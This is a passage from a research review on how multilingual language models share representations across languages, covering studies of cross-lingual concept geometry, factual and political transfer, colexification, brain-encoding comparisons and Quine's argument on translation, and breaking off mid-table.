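Σ is the covariance matrix of all the output vectors. Without it, two unrelated directions could look similar because the whole vocabulary varies strongly along some common axis. Each direction has length 1 by this measure, and a score of 0 means that two contrasts are unrelated. Two contrasts overlap trivially if they share a language. If English, French and German were independent and equally spread out, English–French and English–German would still score 0.5, since both start from English.

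Most contrasts with no language in common scored near 0, as unrelated directions in a large space usually do, so Marinov and colleagues focused on the exceptions. These tended to involve related languages. For instance, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. Contrasts involving German also overlapped with directions for capital letters, probably because German capitalises every noun.

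Within each family, more similar languages were closer together. The four languages formed a tetrahedron, but so do any four points that don't lie in one plane, so the distances are more informative than the shape. Adding a language direction to the model's states made words in that language more likely but barely changed the language of the text it generated, although Srivastav's much stronger interventions did change the output language.

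The labels are therefore mostly separable, but changing one may also affect related languages. Marinov and colleagues suggest that a safety filter developed in English might work partly in Spanish and less well in more distant languages, though they did not test this. Their method starts from single words and their translations, so it can't detect whether the content also differs between languages.

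### English learned beside another language

One way to test content is to add a language to a model's training and see what happens to its English. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 decoders with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and the rest on English plus Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. The text consisted largely of material such as conversations with children, children's books and subtitles. All the models had the same design, tokenizer and training recipe. The comparison of an English-only model with a bilingual one had four steps:

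1. Fit a Procrustes rotation between the two models on 3,000 common English words.
2. Take 1,000 other English concepts, from areas such as food, kinship, religion, clothing and law.
3. In each model, measure where each concept falls along 50 contrasts, such as white–red, rice–bread and individualism–collectivism.
4. For each contrast, average the disagreement between the models over all the concepts.

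In symbols, the disagreement between models A and B on one contrast is

D = average of |x_A · u_A − x_B · u_B|

Here x is a concept's vector after the rotation, and u is a vector of length 1 pointing from one end of the contrast to the other. If "wedding dress" is at 5 on the white–red line in one model and at 7 in the other, the average includes a disagreement of 2 for that concept.

Two English-only models also disagree if they start from different random parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore subtracted the average disagreement between such models, called the seed baseline. The remaining disagreement might be due to the second language.

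Half of a bilingual model's training is in the other language, so no single comparison can match both the amount of English and the total amount of training. The researchers matched each in turn, first with the same English documents for both models and then with different ones. The excess below is the median over the eight languages, and the last column shows it divided by the baseline.

| What the two models have in common | English documents | Seed baseline | Median excess | Excess relative to baseline |
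|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 2.26 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English | Different | 2.26 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training | Same | 3.20 | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training | Different | 3.20 | 0.32 | 10% |

The excess was positive in all 32 cases, but it was much smaller than the chance differences between training runs. In the first row, two English-only models placed a concept 2.26 units apart on average, compared with typically about 2.42 for an English-only and a bilingual model. Two English-only models disagreed on about 77% of a concept's 25 nearest neighbours, compared with about 79% for an English-only and a bilingual model.

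The agreement among the 32 cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. The baseline comes from only three pairs of English-only runs, and all eight languages in a row share it, so an unusually low baseline would inflate every excess in the row. Each bilingual model was a single run. In the first two rows, the bilingual model trained for twice as long as the English-only one, and disagreement between models grows with training. In the last two rows, the bilingual model trained on half as much English. Each difference could explain the excess in its own two rows, but not in all four. Models trained on English plus something other than a human language, such as computer code, would help show how much of the excess is due to language.

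The direction in which English concepts shifted depended on the second language. The same concept could move towards one end of a contrast when the second language was French, for example, and towards the opposite end when it was Persian. In an exploratory comparison of six of the languages, neither script nor language family clearly predicted the size of the differences.

### Why the middle layers matter

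On average, the excess was small at the input, largest in the middle layers and smaller again towards the end. Vector length does not explain the peak, which remained when Mukherjee and colleagues gave every vector the same length. A poorly fitting rotation does not explain it either, because they fitted a new rotation at every layer.

Other studies find the most sharing in these middle layers, where the features in Harrasse and colleagues' models were most multilingual and rotations between Zhou and colleagues' single-language models worked best. If a second language affected only how a model recognises words or chooses its output, its effect on English should be greatest in the early or late layers. A peak in the middle layers suggests that the second language affects what the model computes between those two steps.

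Sharing states across languages could itself cause one language's associations to affect another's. If English and Chinese use the same state for "wedding dress", training on Chinese text about red dresses changes parameters that the model also uses for the English phrase. The shared state would then be a compromise between the two languages' associations, and adding a third language would change it again. Even a state that is language-neutral, in that it is the same for both languages, would therefore depend on which languages the model learned.

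It isn't clear that this happened here, because Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure how much their bilingual models shared between languages. When Rooryck and colleagues trained small decoders on a similar amount of ordinary text, English and Chinese barely aligned. The second language might instead compete with English for parameters and disturb all its concepts to some extent.

A control list of 100 basic physical terms, including parts of the body, gives some support to that simpler account. Associations with these terms should vary less between cultures than associations with food or religious customs, so if cultural associations caused the excess, it should have been small for this list. It was 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the main list. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the second language changes English representations generally. The results therefore don't establish their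 wedding dress example, in which Chinese text moves the English representation of "wedding dress" closer to red, though such an effect is possible. They also didn't test whether the differences change what the models write.

### Facts that are available in only some languages

Larger models do show differences in their answers between languages. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use a fact in languages other than the one they learned it in. The researchers looked for articles that existed in only one of 12 languages' Wikipedias. For example, only the German one had an article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The researchers turned these articles into questions, removed those about general knowledge, and had people check the translations into the other languages. This left 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

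The transfer score counts only facts that the model knows in the source language:

transfer = answers correct in both the source and target languages / answers correct in the source language

GPT-4o scored highest, at 67.0%, followed by Gemini 2.0 Pro at 65.0%. Four small open models scored between 17% and 40%. Among seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, the score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but only about seven points more as the model grew more than fivefold beyond that. The larger models still answered more questions correctly overall, so they were learning more facts without getting much better at sharing them between languages. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may do better.

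Script made a large difference. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the score was 100% from German to Indonesian, which are unrelated but both use the Latin alphabet, and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. Transfer also depended on direction, averaging 78.6% from Hindi and 59.6% into Hindi. Part of this gap could be due to selection, because the few obscure facts a model can recall in Hindi may be ones that appeared especially often in its training data.

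A model could fail this test because it cannot find the fact or because it cannot express the answer in the target language. Goldman and colleagues distinguished these by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help:

| Help given with the question | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3% |
| A suggestion to use knowledge from another language | 64.4% |
| The name of the source language | 70.0% |
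| The article's title in the source language | 75.8% |
| The text containing the answer | 96.0% |

When given the text, the model nearly always answered correctly, so most failures did not come from trouble understanding the question or writing the answer. Naming the source language added no facts about the subject, yet it raised the score by almost eight points. The simplest explanation is that the model had stored some facts in a form that a question in another language did not reliably activate. The name of the language could also have helped the model guess, for instance by suggesting that the answer was probably a German name.

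Blum and colleagues' synthetic-data account predicts both the effect of script and separate stores for facts like these, which only one language's writers discuss.

A model may have seen text about a subject in a language even if that language's Wikipedia has no article on it. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controls for this more directly by removing Persian text about the people and things in its questions before continuing a model's training. The model then chose the right answer in Persian 39.9% of the time for facts it could recall in English. For facts it couldn't recall in English, it scored 24.4%, slightly below the 26.0% estimated for a model without the relevant knowledge. If the model also guesses correctly 26% of the time when it can't access a fact it recalls in English, it had access in Persian to only about 19% of those facts.

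### Political answers in different languages

The opinions models express also vary with the language of the prompt. In *Clash of Languages*, Wang (2026) had 11 models from five countries generate roughly 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. The passages argued for a position, argued against it or were meant to be neutral. For each combination of model, language and topic, Wang trained a linear classifier to separate the vectors of the passages for and against, then used it to score the neutral ones. If the neutral passages fall closer to those in favour, the model's supposedly neutral writing leans in favour.

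The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in this neutral point as the choice of model did. The models also varied in similar ways. Each model's pattern across languages and topics correlated, on average, at 0.61 with the average pattern of the other ten. Someone who switches to another company's model will therefore tend to find much the same differences between languages.

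Shared training text could produce such a pattern, but so could the measurement. If the arguments against a policy were unusually extreme in one language, the halfway point would move towards them, and an unchanged neutral passage would appear to favour the policy. If one embedding model produced all the vectors, its own differences between languages would also appear in every model's results. In a separate test, 14.5% of the pairs of opposing passages treated the two sides unevenly. The uneven pairs were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and leaned the same way in every model.

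*Clash of Languages* is one of several recent studies of political bias across languages, and they do not all agree:

- *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that answers in English were the most left-wing and libertarian of those in 14 languages, while answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian were more centrist or right-leaning. Larger models mostly varied less.
- *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used, for example in the dispute between Greece and Turkey over Aegean islands. The Chinese model DeepSeek, however, never left its pro-government positions on issues concerning China.
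- *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) asked models to judge between countries, such as the United States and China, and found that translating the prompts into Russian, French and Chinese changed the answers only marginally.
- *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared five models in English, Spanish and French. Between 40% and 50% of the rankings of one model against another reversed when the language changed, but the models did not shift in a common direction.

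The absence of a common direction does not fit well with Wang's result that models share a pattern. With only three languages, all Western European, there may have been less of a pattern to find. Some of the variation also comes from the wording of the questions. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that independent translations and paraphrases changed the results, so it could not completely separate the effect of language from that of wording.

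### Concepts, associations or output

A difference in answers doesn't show where in the network it began. Wang's results, for example, would look the same if Arabic and English prompts activated different concepts of immigration, one concept with different associations, or one complete opinion that the late layers worded differently.

The failures of factual transfer are easier to interpret. The best explanation is that models have common concepts for many people and things, but can recall some facts about them only when the context includes cues from the language in which they learned those facts. Language-specific output cannot be the main cause, because the model answered correctly in the target language when it had the text. Separate concepts for each language are also an unlikely cause in most cases. A model could fail to name Brad Pitt's German dubbing actor in Japanese without having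 a separate German concept of Pitt, and naming the source language would not repair a missing concept.

Models' political answers seem to be shared across languages to a considerable degree. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) asked models to answer as people with particular ideologies in 14 languages. Changing the language often moved the answers by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass, but usually preserved the order of the ideologies. Answers given as a left-wing libertarian in one language stayed closer to left-wing libertarian answers in the other languages than to right-wing authoritarian ones. The paper attributes this to a common representation of ideology, and the slight shifts to translation and each language's word frequencies.

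A training experiment gives stronger evidence. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) first found few differences between the opinions that models expressed in five Western languages. They then trained the models to prefer certain political views, using only English examples, and opinions in all five languages moved by almost the same amount. If the models stored opinions separately for each language, training in English should have left opinions in the other four largely unchanged. The result may not hold for languages such as Arabic or Hindi, which differ from English in script and in much of what their texts discuss.

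So political answers may combine a shared opinion with adjustments for each language. Those adjustments could be associations that enter in the middle layers or wording choices in the late layers. The middle-layer peak in *Double Trouble* shows that a second language can affect more than wording. It does not settle the question for deployed models, because Mukherjee and colleagues compared English across separate small models rather than two languages within one model.

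Activation patching could distinguish between these possibilities. An experimenter could save the state for "immigration" from an Arabic prompt and copy it into the English version at a middle layer. If the English answer moved towards the Arabic one, the state itself would carry the difference, either as a separate concept or as associations already attached to a shared one. If the answer stayed the same, the difference would have to come from the surrounding language cues or from later layers. Separate concepts would also cause errors of meaning in translation prompts. Dumas and colleagues' results make separate concepts unlikely for everyday objects, but they would be more plausible for words such as "freedom" or "honour".

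## Comparison with human vocabularies and human brains

Almost all the evidence so far compares a model's languages with one another. If the component they share reflects how people understand language, it should also match evidence from people, such as which concepts their languages express with the same word and how their brains respond to speech. Comparison with vocabularies is the weaker check, because models learn from text that uses those vocabularies.

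### One word for two concepts

Spanish uses one word, *dedo*, for both "finger" and "toe", and Russian uses *ruka* for both "hand" and "arm". Linguists call this colexification. Some cases are accidents, such as English "bark", which means both the skin of a tree and the sound of a dog. But if unrelated languages repeatedly colexify the same two concepts, people probably find those concepts similar. CLICS, a database covering thousands of languages, records which concepts each language colexifies.

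In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, Mathewson used the CLICS database to test NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. The test used words for 101 basic concepts, such as "water" and "tree", in 135 languages, with each word placed in the English sentence "I saw a ___ near the river". Pairs of concepts that at least three language families express with the same word had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.29 for pairs that share a word in no language in the database. Pairs that share a word in only one family averaged 0.30, as one would expect if many of those overlaps are accidental.

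The averages, 0.37 and 0.29, are 1.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). The first version of the paper, from March 2026, gave 0.96. The two groups still overlap. By the paper's figures, a random colexified pair is more similar than a random pair from the other group about 75% of the time. The effect barely changed when Mathewson left out every language that uses the same word for both concepts.

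However, Meta trained NLLB-200 on sentences paired with their translations, which directly showed the model which words correspond. This training alone could produce the colexification effect. English translations of the Russian word *ruka* sometimes use "hand" and sometimes "arm", which would tend to move the model's representations of the two English words closer together. Leaving Russian out of the comparison afterwards doesn't undo this. The result is good evidence that the model learned how the world's vocabularies group concepts, but much weaker evidence that it matches anything in speakers' minds beyond that.

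Berlin and Kay proposed in 1969 that languages acquire basic colour words in a typical order, with black and white first, then red, and purple, pink and orange last. The positions of 11 colours along the main direction in which NLLB-200's colour vectors vary have a correlation of 0.89 with this order. Words for the earlier colours also tend to be shorter, and controlling for length lowered the correlation to 0.70. These words tend to be more common too, which could explain some of the remaining correlation.

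### How much of a word's vector is its concept

Mathewson also measured how well the additive equation fits by splitting the variation among all the vectors into a part that depends on the concept, a part that depends on the language, and a remainder that neither explains alone.

| Source of variation | Word in the English sentence | Word alone |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 64.4% | 44.7% |
| Language | 3.8% | 25.7% |
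| Remainder | 31.8% | 29.6% |

The English sentence removes most of the difference between languages before any correction. This is why mean-centering helped only modestly in that condition. The measure was

grouping = average distance between concepts / average distance between translations of one concept

With the English sentence, centering raised this ratio from 2.25 to 2.69, a factor of 1.19. For words alone, it raised the ratio from 1.15, barely above the 1.01 expected from random labels, to 2.46, a factor of 2.14. The factor for words alone better indicates how much a language offset hides common structure, because the other factor partly reflects the English context around every word.

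The equation leaves nearly a third of the variation unexplained, even in a model trained on translations. Some of this remaining variation is systematic. When a language's vector for "man" differs from the equation's prediction, its vector for "woman" tends to differ in a similar direction, while the deviations of unrelated concepts are independent.

The language part also reflects history. Among closely related languages, such as those within the Romance or Bantu groups, distance in the model had a rank correlation of 0.65 with how different the languages' basic words sound. The correlation was still 0.57 for related pairs written in different scripts, such as Hindi and Urdu, so shared strings can't fully explain it. Over all 88 languages in this test, the correlation was only 0.13. Most pairs of languages are unrelated, and their words sound about equally different, so there is little variation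 for distance in the model to correlate with.

### Which meanings match across vocabularies

A multilingual model may align words across languages more closely than speakers' usage does. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings*, compared the semantic neighbourhoods of 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. If "dog" is close to "wolf" and "cat" in English text, for instance, its Turkish translation should be close to the Turkish words for those animals.

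Words for numbers, quantities and family relations aligned best. Thompson and colleagues point out that these domains have a lot of internal structure. For example, "seven" falls between "six" and "eight" whatever the speaker's culture. Words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts aligned less well, although one might expect people everywhere to categorise animals and plants in the same way.

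NLLB-200 gives a partly different ranking. Its vectors for translations were most similar for words about people (0.77) and nature (0.72), and least similar for pronouns (0.45), with actions in between (0.54). Actions align relatively poorly in both studies, but the results for nature differ. One reason may be that the studies measured different things, since two translations can have similar vectors but different neighbours. Training on translations also rewards a model for treating the usual translation of "tree" as equivalent to "tree", even if speakers use the words differently.

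*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023) covers 35 languages and reports that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones, though both vary with the geographical and cultural distance between speakers. This supports the earlier suggestion that "freedom" is more likely than "lemon" to have separate concepts. Besides Wikipedia articles, the data included 38,500 English test essays by native speakers of the same languages, so differences in how people organise meanings may remain even when they all write in English.

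### Predicting brain activity in an unseen language

Brain recordings are a stronger check, since language models don't normally train on them. Neuroscientists already knew that all languages engage the same network of regions, mainly in the left hemisphere. As Veerakone (2026) explains in *Many languages, one common neural code*, it was less clear whether those regions process different languages in the same way.

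To find out, researchers build an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a language model's hidden states. At each time t, it multiplies the numbers in the hidden state for the words a person is hearing by a set of weights:

predicted activity(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + w_d x_d(t)

A regression predicts brain activity from the model's vectors, using weights fitted to recordings from some of the listeners. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity in recordings not used for fitting. If weights fitted on Korean and Arabic listeners also predict activity in Italian listeners, the model's vectors and the listeners' brains must share something that does not depend on the language.

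De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages*, compared 20 multilingual models with brain activity measured by functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. For the first 12 languages, they reused recordings from a 2022 project. In that project, native speakers of 45 languages listened to *Alice in Wonderland*, according to Scimex's *From Arabic to Ukrainian*. The study's 21 languages include French, Turkish, Korean, Marathi and Lithuanian (Pace, 2026, *Il cervello umano usa un codice universale per comprendere tutte le lingue*).

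For each of the 12 languages, de Varda and colleagues fitted the weights on the other 11 and predicted responses in the one left out. All the models did better than chance, including across language families. The team then recorded speakers of nine more languages. Weights fitted on the first 12 languages also predicted these speakers' responses, as did weights from English experiments in which people had read separate sentences or listened to other stories.

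The full study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in November 2026 as *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain*. According to its preprint, the average correlation was about 0.23 for models fitted and tested on the same language and about 0.22 for models tested on an unseen language. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in the recordings. Much of the rest may be noise that no model could predict, particularly because each language had only two or three participants.

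The tests that produced 0.22 and 0.23 had different training data, as a public review of the first preprint points out (*Open reviews*, 2025). The regression for an unseen language was trained on data from many languages, while the other was trained on data from a few people who spoke one language. The larger and more varied data could have compensated for a real loss in moving between languages, so the two similar results don't establish that nearly everything the models predict is common to all languages.

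The same reviewer noted two choices that might favour a common component. The researchers located each person's language network with an English task, which could pick out regions that respond to several languages. They also excluded recordings from languages whose listeners' responses did not rise and fall together. The reviewer still found the results compelling overall, and the researchers revised the paper before publication.

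### What the predictor could be using

A predictor of brain activity can succeed without using meaning. Suppose brain activity rises in every language when a word is unexpected, and one direction in the model's shared space also tracks how unexpected a word is. A regression would give that direction a large weight, and the weight would carry over from Korean to Italian even though it had nothing to do with what either text was about. Topic could have a similar effect if, for example, passages about people produced more activity than passages about objects.

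De Varda and colleagues ran controls for some of these possibilities. Word length and frequency did not account for the results, and they found no evidence that transfer depended on how similar two languages were in syntax or sound. They conclude that the common component is mainly meaning. Weights from other English material also worked, so the predictor probably did not learn something peculiar to *Alice in Wonderland*.

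Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Why language models predict brain activity across all languages*, studied people listening to stories in three languages. They found that neither how surprising each word was nor how far the model compressed its information explained the match between the model and brain activity. They attribute the match to simpler correspondences between word meanings. If they are right, the predictions draw on meaning, but may depend more on individual words and their topics than on what whole sentences say.

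De Varda and colleagues also averaged their measurements across all regions of the language network and all listeners of a language, so the encoding model predicted how active the whole network was at each moment. Two sentences with unrelated meanings could produce the same overall activity, so a correct prediction does not identify which concept the listeners had in mind.

They also found that transfer was best in the models that aligned translations most closely. The same would be true of almost any signal shared across languages, because fixed weights, such as a prediction head trained on English, can work on a second language only if the model's states for the two languages are aligned. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models' shared space resembles the brain's.

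*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* avoids the averaging problem by predicting activity at many separate points in the brain. Over a hundred native speakers of English, Chinese or French heard *The Little Prince* in their own language, and weights from one group predicted the responses of the others, both in language regions and in areas associated with broader comprehension. But everyone heard the same story, so the shared topic and plot could contribute to the match. This study and the one by De Varda and colleagues partly compensate for each other's weaknesses, since theirs used different materials and this one had larger groups and finer detail.

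*Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning language models on brain recordings from bilingual people. Afterwards, the models predicted brain activity better and improved on most language tasks, including in languages the participants did not speak fluently. The recordings evidently contain information that is useful in several languages, though it is unclear from the improvement what kind of information this is.

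### Two languages in one brain

Bilingual people allow a cleaner comparison, because the same brain processes both languages. Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) reports fMRI scans of people reading stories in English and Chinese. Their brains represented meaning in largely the same way in both languages, with finer, systematic differences between the two.

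Recordings from individual brain cells suggest what those similarities and differences could look like. *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which each language produced its own patterns of cell activity, but the relations between word meanings were the same in both. This resembles Zhou and colleagues' separately trained models, which had similar shapes in different coordinates. The study included only four people, all English–Spanish bilinguals being treated for epilepsy (Baylor College of Medicine, *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*).

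Brains may also share operations that are not themselves word meanings. Chen and Blanco-Elorrieta (2026), in *A Shared Neural Mechanism for Abstract Grammatical Computations across Languages in Bilinguals*, studied how 23 highly proficient Spanish–English bilinguals choose between singular and plural. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity millisecond by millisecond. Participants saw a noun, heard a cue and said the noun in the right form:

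| Noun on screen | Cue | Response | Must fit the noun to a number? | Does its form change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | "two" | boats | Yes | Yes |
| boats | "two" | boats | Yes | No |
| tuna | "two" | tuna | Yes | No |
| boats | "say" | boats | No | No |

The Spanish version used *un* ("one"), *dos* ("two") and *di* ("say"). Comparing these conditions separates the grammatical operation from the meaning "more than one" and from the sound of an added "s". The experiment also included invented words that could belong to either language, to test whether the operation depends on knowing the noun.

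Fitting a word to its grammatical context engaged left frontal and temporal regions of the brain from about a tenth of a second after the cue began. Chen and Blanco-Elorrieta trained classifiers to recognise this operation from patterns of brain activity. The classifiers worked across the two languages, across different plural endings and on the invented words. The researchers conclude that both languages use one abstract mechanism. The attention heads for verb endings that Gidi and colleagues studied in language models are a rough parallel, though the team never patched from one language to another.

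The cues allow another explanation. Every trial that required the operation had a number word, and every repetition trial had "say" or *di*. A classifier could therefore have relied partly on the difference between hearing a number and hearing an instruction to repeat, which is the same in both languages. Spanish and English are also an easy case, since both form plurals with "-s", "-es" or no ending. Chen and Blanco-Elorrieta chose them to keep the forms constant while the language changed. Arabic, which turns *kitāb* ("book") into *kutub* ("books") by changing the vowels, would be a harder test of whether the mechanism is independent of how a language forms its plurals.

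## Does shared geometry amount to language-independent meaning?

Someone who thinks that multilingual models contain language-independent meaning could argue as follows:

1. Translation equivalents have corresponding states in a model, and some of those states are interchangeable.
2. Shared strings and shared parameters do not explain this.
3. The best remaining explanation is that the states encode what translations have in common.
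4. What translations have in common is meaning that belongs to no language.

The states would then encode language-independent meaning. Experiments provide evidence about the first three steps. The last is a claim about meaning itself, and philosophers were disputing it decades before multilingual networks existed.

### Corresponding states, strings and parameters

The first premise claims only partial interchangeability, and it is true of many words and simple facts. Retrieval tests only require a translation to beat the other candidates. Many swapping tests used single words for things like books and lemons, though Körner and colleagues got similar results with nouns that included abstract and rare ones. A state could pass both kinds of test and still omit most of what a sentence says. The experiments therefore don't show interchangeability for the whole content of a paragraph, and the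 conclusion can't cover more than the premise does.

The premise about strings and parameters has a more serious problem. Removing shared strings lowered encoders' accuracy by about one point, but it eliminated most of the transfer in Kallini and colleagues' decoders. Giving each language its own layers caused a similarly large loss of transfer in encoders.

The best reply uses the earlier distinction between the shape of an arrangement and its coordinates. Zhou and colleagues' single-language networks had similar shapes without sharing vocabulary or parameters, so two languages may need shared strings and parameters only to have the same coordinates. The premise still holds if it is about shape. But some of the most impressive evidence, the swaps inside a single model, depends on shared coordinates and so partly on shared strings and parameters. The case for shared content therefore has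 to rest more on the separately trained networks.

### What else translations share

"The bridge closed on Monday" and "El puente cerró el lunes" have nearly the same meaning. They also share a topic and much of their grammar, and their words appear in similar contexts. Newspapers in both languages report bridge closures because bridges close wherever the two languages are spoken. Any of these similarities could give the two sentences corresponding states in a model.

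If a model represented only the topic, it would confuse "The bridge closed on Monday" with "The bridge opened on Monday". Retrieval tests seldom include such near misses, so a model could score high by representing only the topic. Libovický and colleagues found that cosine similarity barely distinguished good translations from flawed ones. Swapping tests are more informative. France and Italy belong to the same topic, but swapping in a state for "France" raised the probability of "Paris". "Book" and "lemon" have the same grammatical role, so grammar can't explain why the model wrote *libro* instead of *limone*. In some errors, such as "dress" for "skirt", only the general area of meaning seems to have carried over.

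Matching geometry can also mislead researchers about how two systems work. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed that systems can respond to different features and still have matching similarity structures if those features happen to vary together in the test items. For example, if the long sentences in a test set were also the formal ones, a network that encoded length would match one that encoded formality. Researchers can guard against this by choosing sentences in which the features vary independently, or by intervening on the networks' internal states instead of only measuring them.

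Co-occurrence is harder to separate from meaning. K and colleagues' experiments suggested that most transfer between encoders comes from which words occur together. "Hot" and "cold" occur with many of the same words, so a crude record of each word's neighbours would be nearly the same for both. A more detailed record would distinguish them, since people write "too hot to touch" and "cold enough for a coat". Adding detail captures more differences in meaning, provided that people's writing reflects those differences. A complete record would be a record of meaning if a word's meaning is its use, but only evidence about meaning if meaning is what the word refers to or what speakers intend by it.

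The remaining alternative explanation is that texts in both languages describe the same world. In some cases, this is better described as the way the network acquires meaning than as an alternative to meaning. English and German texts both mention dogs and leads together because speakers of both languages walk dogs on leads. If that is why "dog" and *Hund* have similar neighbours, the similarity depends on facts about dogs, and the network has learned some of those facts from text.

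Texts can also match because of how people produce them. Editors of Wikipedias in different languages cover the same list of countries in the same order, sometimes by translating one another's articles. These habits would make the texts match even if every article were false. Blum and colleagues' models aligned facts about invented people, so alignment does not require a real subject.

So the common world can give networks a route to meaning if the match between languages depends on how things are, but it is a rival explanation if the match depends on what writers choose to cover. To tell which, one could train an English network only on text about Canada and a Spanish one only on text about Peru. If "bridge" and *puente* still corresponded, the choice of subjects could not be the reason. The closest existing evidence is mixed. Changing the source of the text did little harm to Wu and colleagues'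 encoders, but splitting a short book between two languages made Dufter and Schütze's much worse.

Topic and grammar, then, don't fully explain the shared geometry for common nouns and simple facts. Detailed patterns of use explain the rest, and these are similar across languages partly because their speakers live in the same world. Many people would call these patterns meaning, but that doesn't settle whether the meaning is independent of any particular language.

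### Quine's objection

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher Quine denied that a sentence and its translation express some further thing that is neutral between them. He later called the view he opposed the "myth of a museum" (quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies*, 2013). In this museum, meanings are the exhibits and words are their labels, so switching languages only changes the labels. A network with a neutral space in the middle and a vocabulary for each language at the output looks a lot like that museum.

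Quine imagines a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and finds that speakers agree exactly when an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?". Quine says that the two one-word sentences have the same stimulus meaning, which means that the same experiences prompt people to agree to each, and the same experiences prompt them to disagree.

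This leaves open whether the word applies to rabbits, to attached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, and anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage.

The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after deciding which expression in the language means "the same". If a likely candidate is translated as "are the same", the speakers' answers show that gavagais are rabbits, but if it is translated as "are stages of the same animal", the same answers show that they are rabbit stages. A change in one part of the translation compensates for a change in another.

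Quine concludes that linguists could write translation manuals that all fit everything speakers are disposed to say but translate countless sentences in incompatible ways. He means that there is no fact about which manual is correct, not just that we can't find out.

Rabbit stages are a contrived example, but Quine later found a more natural one in Japanese. A Japanese phrase for "five oxen" contains a numeral, a classifier used for animals, and *ushi*. A translator can treat *ushi* as a word for a single ox and the classifier as part of the numeral. The translator can also treat *ushi* as a word like "cattle" and the classifier as a word like "head" in "five head of cattle". The whole phrase has the same meaning under both readings.

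### The bilingual with one state for both sentences

In *Word and Object*, Quine replies to an objection, and his reply also fits multilingual models well. The objection is that a bilingual person must be able to tell which translations are right, because a sentence and its translation correspond to a single condition of that person's nerves. Quine grants that there is such a condition. But he replies that a second bilingual could speak each language exactly as the first does and still have nerves that pair the sentences differently. The two would disagree only when asked to translate. A single condition for two sentences therefore shows how one person pairs them, but doesn't make that pairing correct.

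By the same reasoning, a network that represents both "rabbit" and *lapin* with one state has a built-in translation manual, and finding that state shows which manual the network uses.

A defender of neutral meaning can answer that networks never seem to match the rival translation manual of Quine's second bilingual. Networks that start from different random parameters, and even networks trained on one language each, end up in arrangements where human translations correspond. If nothing favoured one manual over its rivals, we should expect some networks to match the rivals.

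Quine attributes this kind of agreement to shared preferences. Linguists also tend to settle on the same translation manual, because they assume that a short word is more likely to mean "rabbit" than "rabbit part" and prefer translations whose parts line up with the parts of the original. He objects to such rules only when people mistake them for laws about the speakers. The Procrustes rotation is a rule of the same type, since it treats the map that best preserves distances as the right one, and the training procedure may also favour some arrangements over others. The convergence establishes that similar learners, given similar text, pair sentences in similar ways, which is a substantial discovery but one that Quine could accept.

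He would also object that the test is too easy. He thinks Hungarian is simple to translate into English because the two peoples share a long cultural history and have established equivalents, and that this ease encourages the illusion that a sentence and its translation express one neutral proposition. The languages in most of the experiments have been in contact for centuries, and much of their training text comes from the same internet. His argument concerns the language of a people whom outsiders have never met, and no large body of text exists for such a language.

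Whether shared geometry amounts to language-independent meaning depends largely on what counts as evidence. Quine considers only how speakers respond to what they see and hear, and deliberately excludes what happens inside their heads. Researchers can inspect and change a network's internal states. They could test, for instance, whether the state for *ushi* works in an English computation that needs a countable noun. If internal computation helps determine meaning, such tests provide more evidence than Quine's linguist had. Quine would take the results to describe only the internal workings of another bilingual, which in his view don't determine meaning.

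A text-only network has less evidence than Quine's linguist in one respect. Quine held that translations can diverge least for sentences tied directly to experience, such as "Gavagai" said in front of a rabbit. The network has no such sentences because it is trained only on text.

### Matching words by distance alone

Quine's argument depends on there being more than one good way to match two languages, and we can use geometry to count them. Suppose the distances between the English words *parent*, *mother* and *father* are the same as those between their German translations, *Elternteil*, *Mutter* and *Vater*.

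| Pair of words | Distance in case A | Distance in case B |
|---|---|---|
| parent–mother | 2 | 2 |
| parent–father | 2 | 3 |
| mother–father | 3 | 4 |

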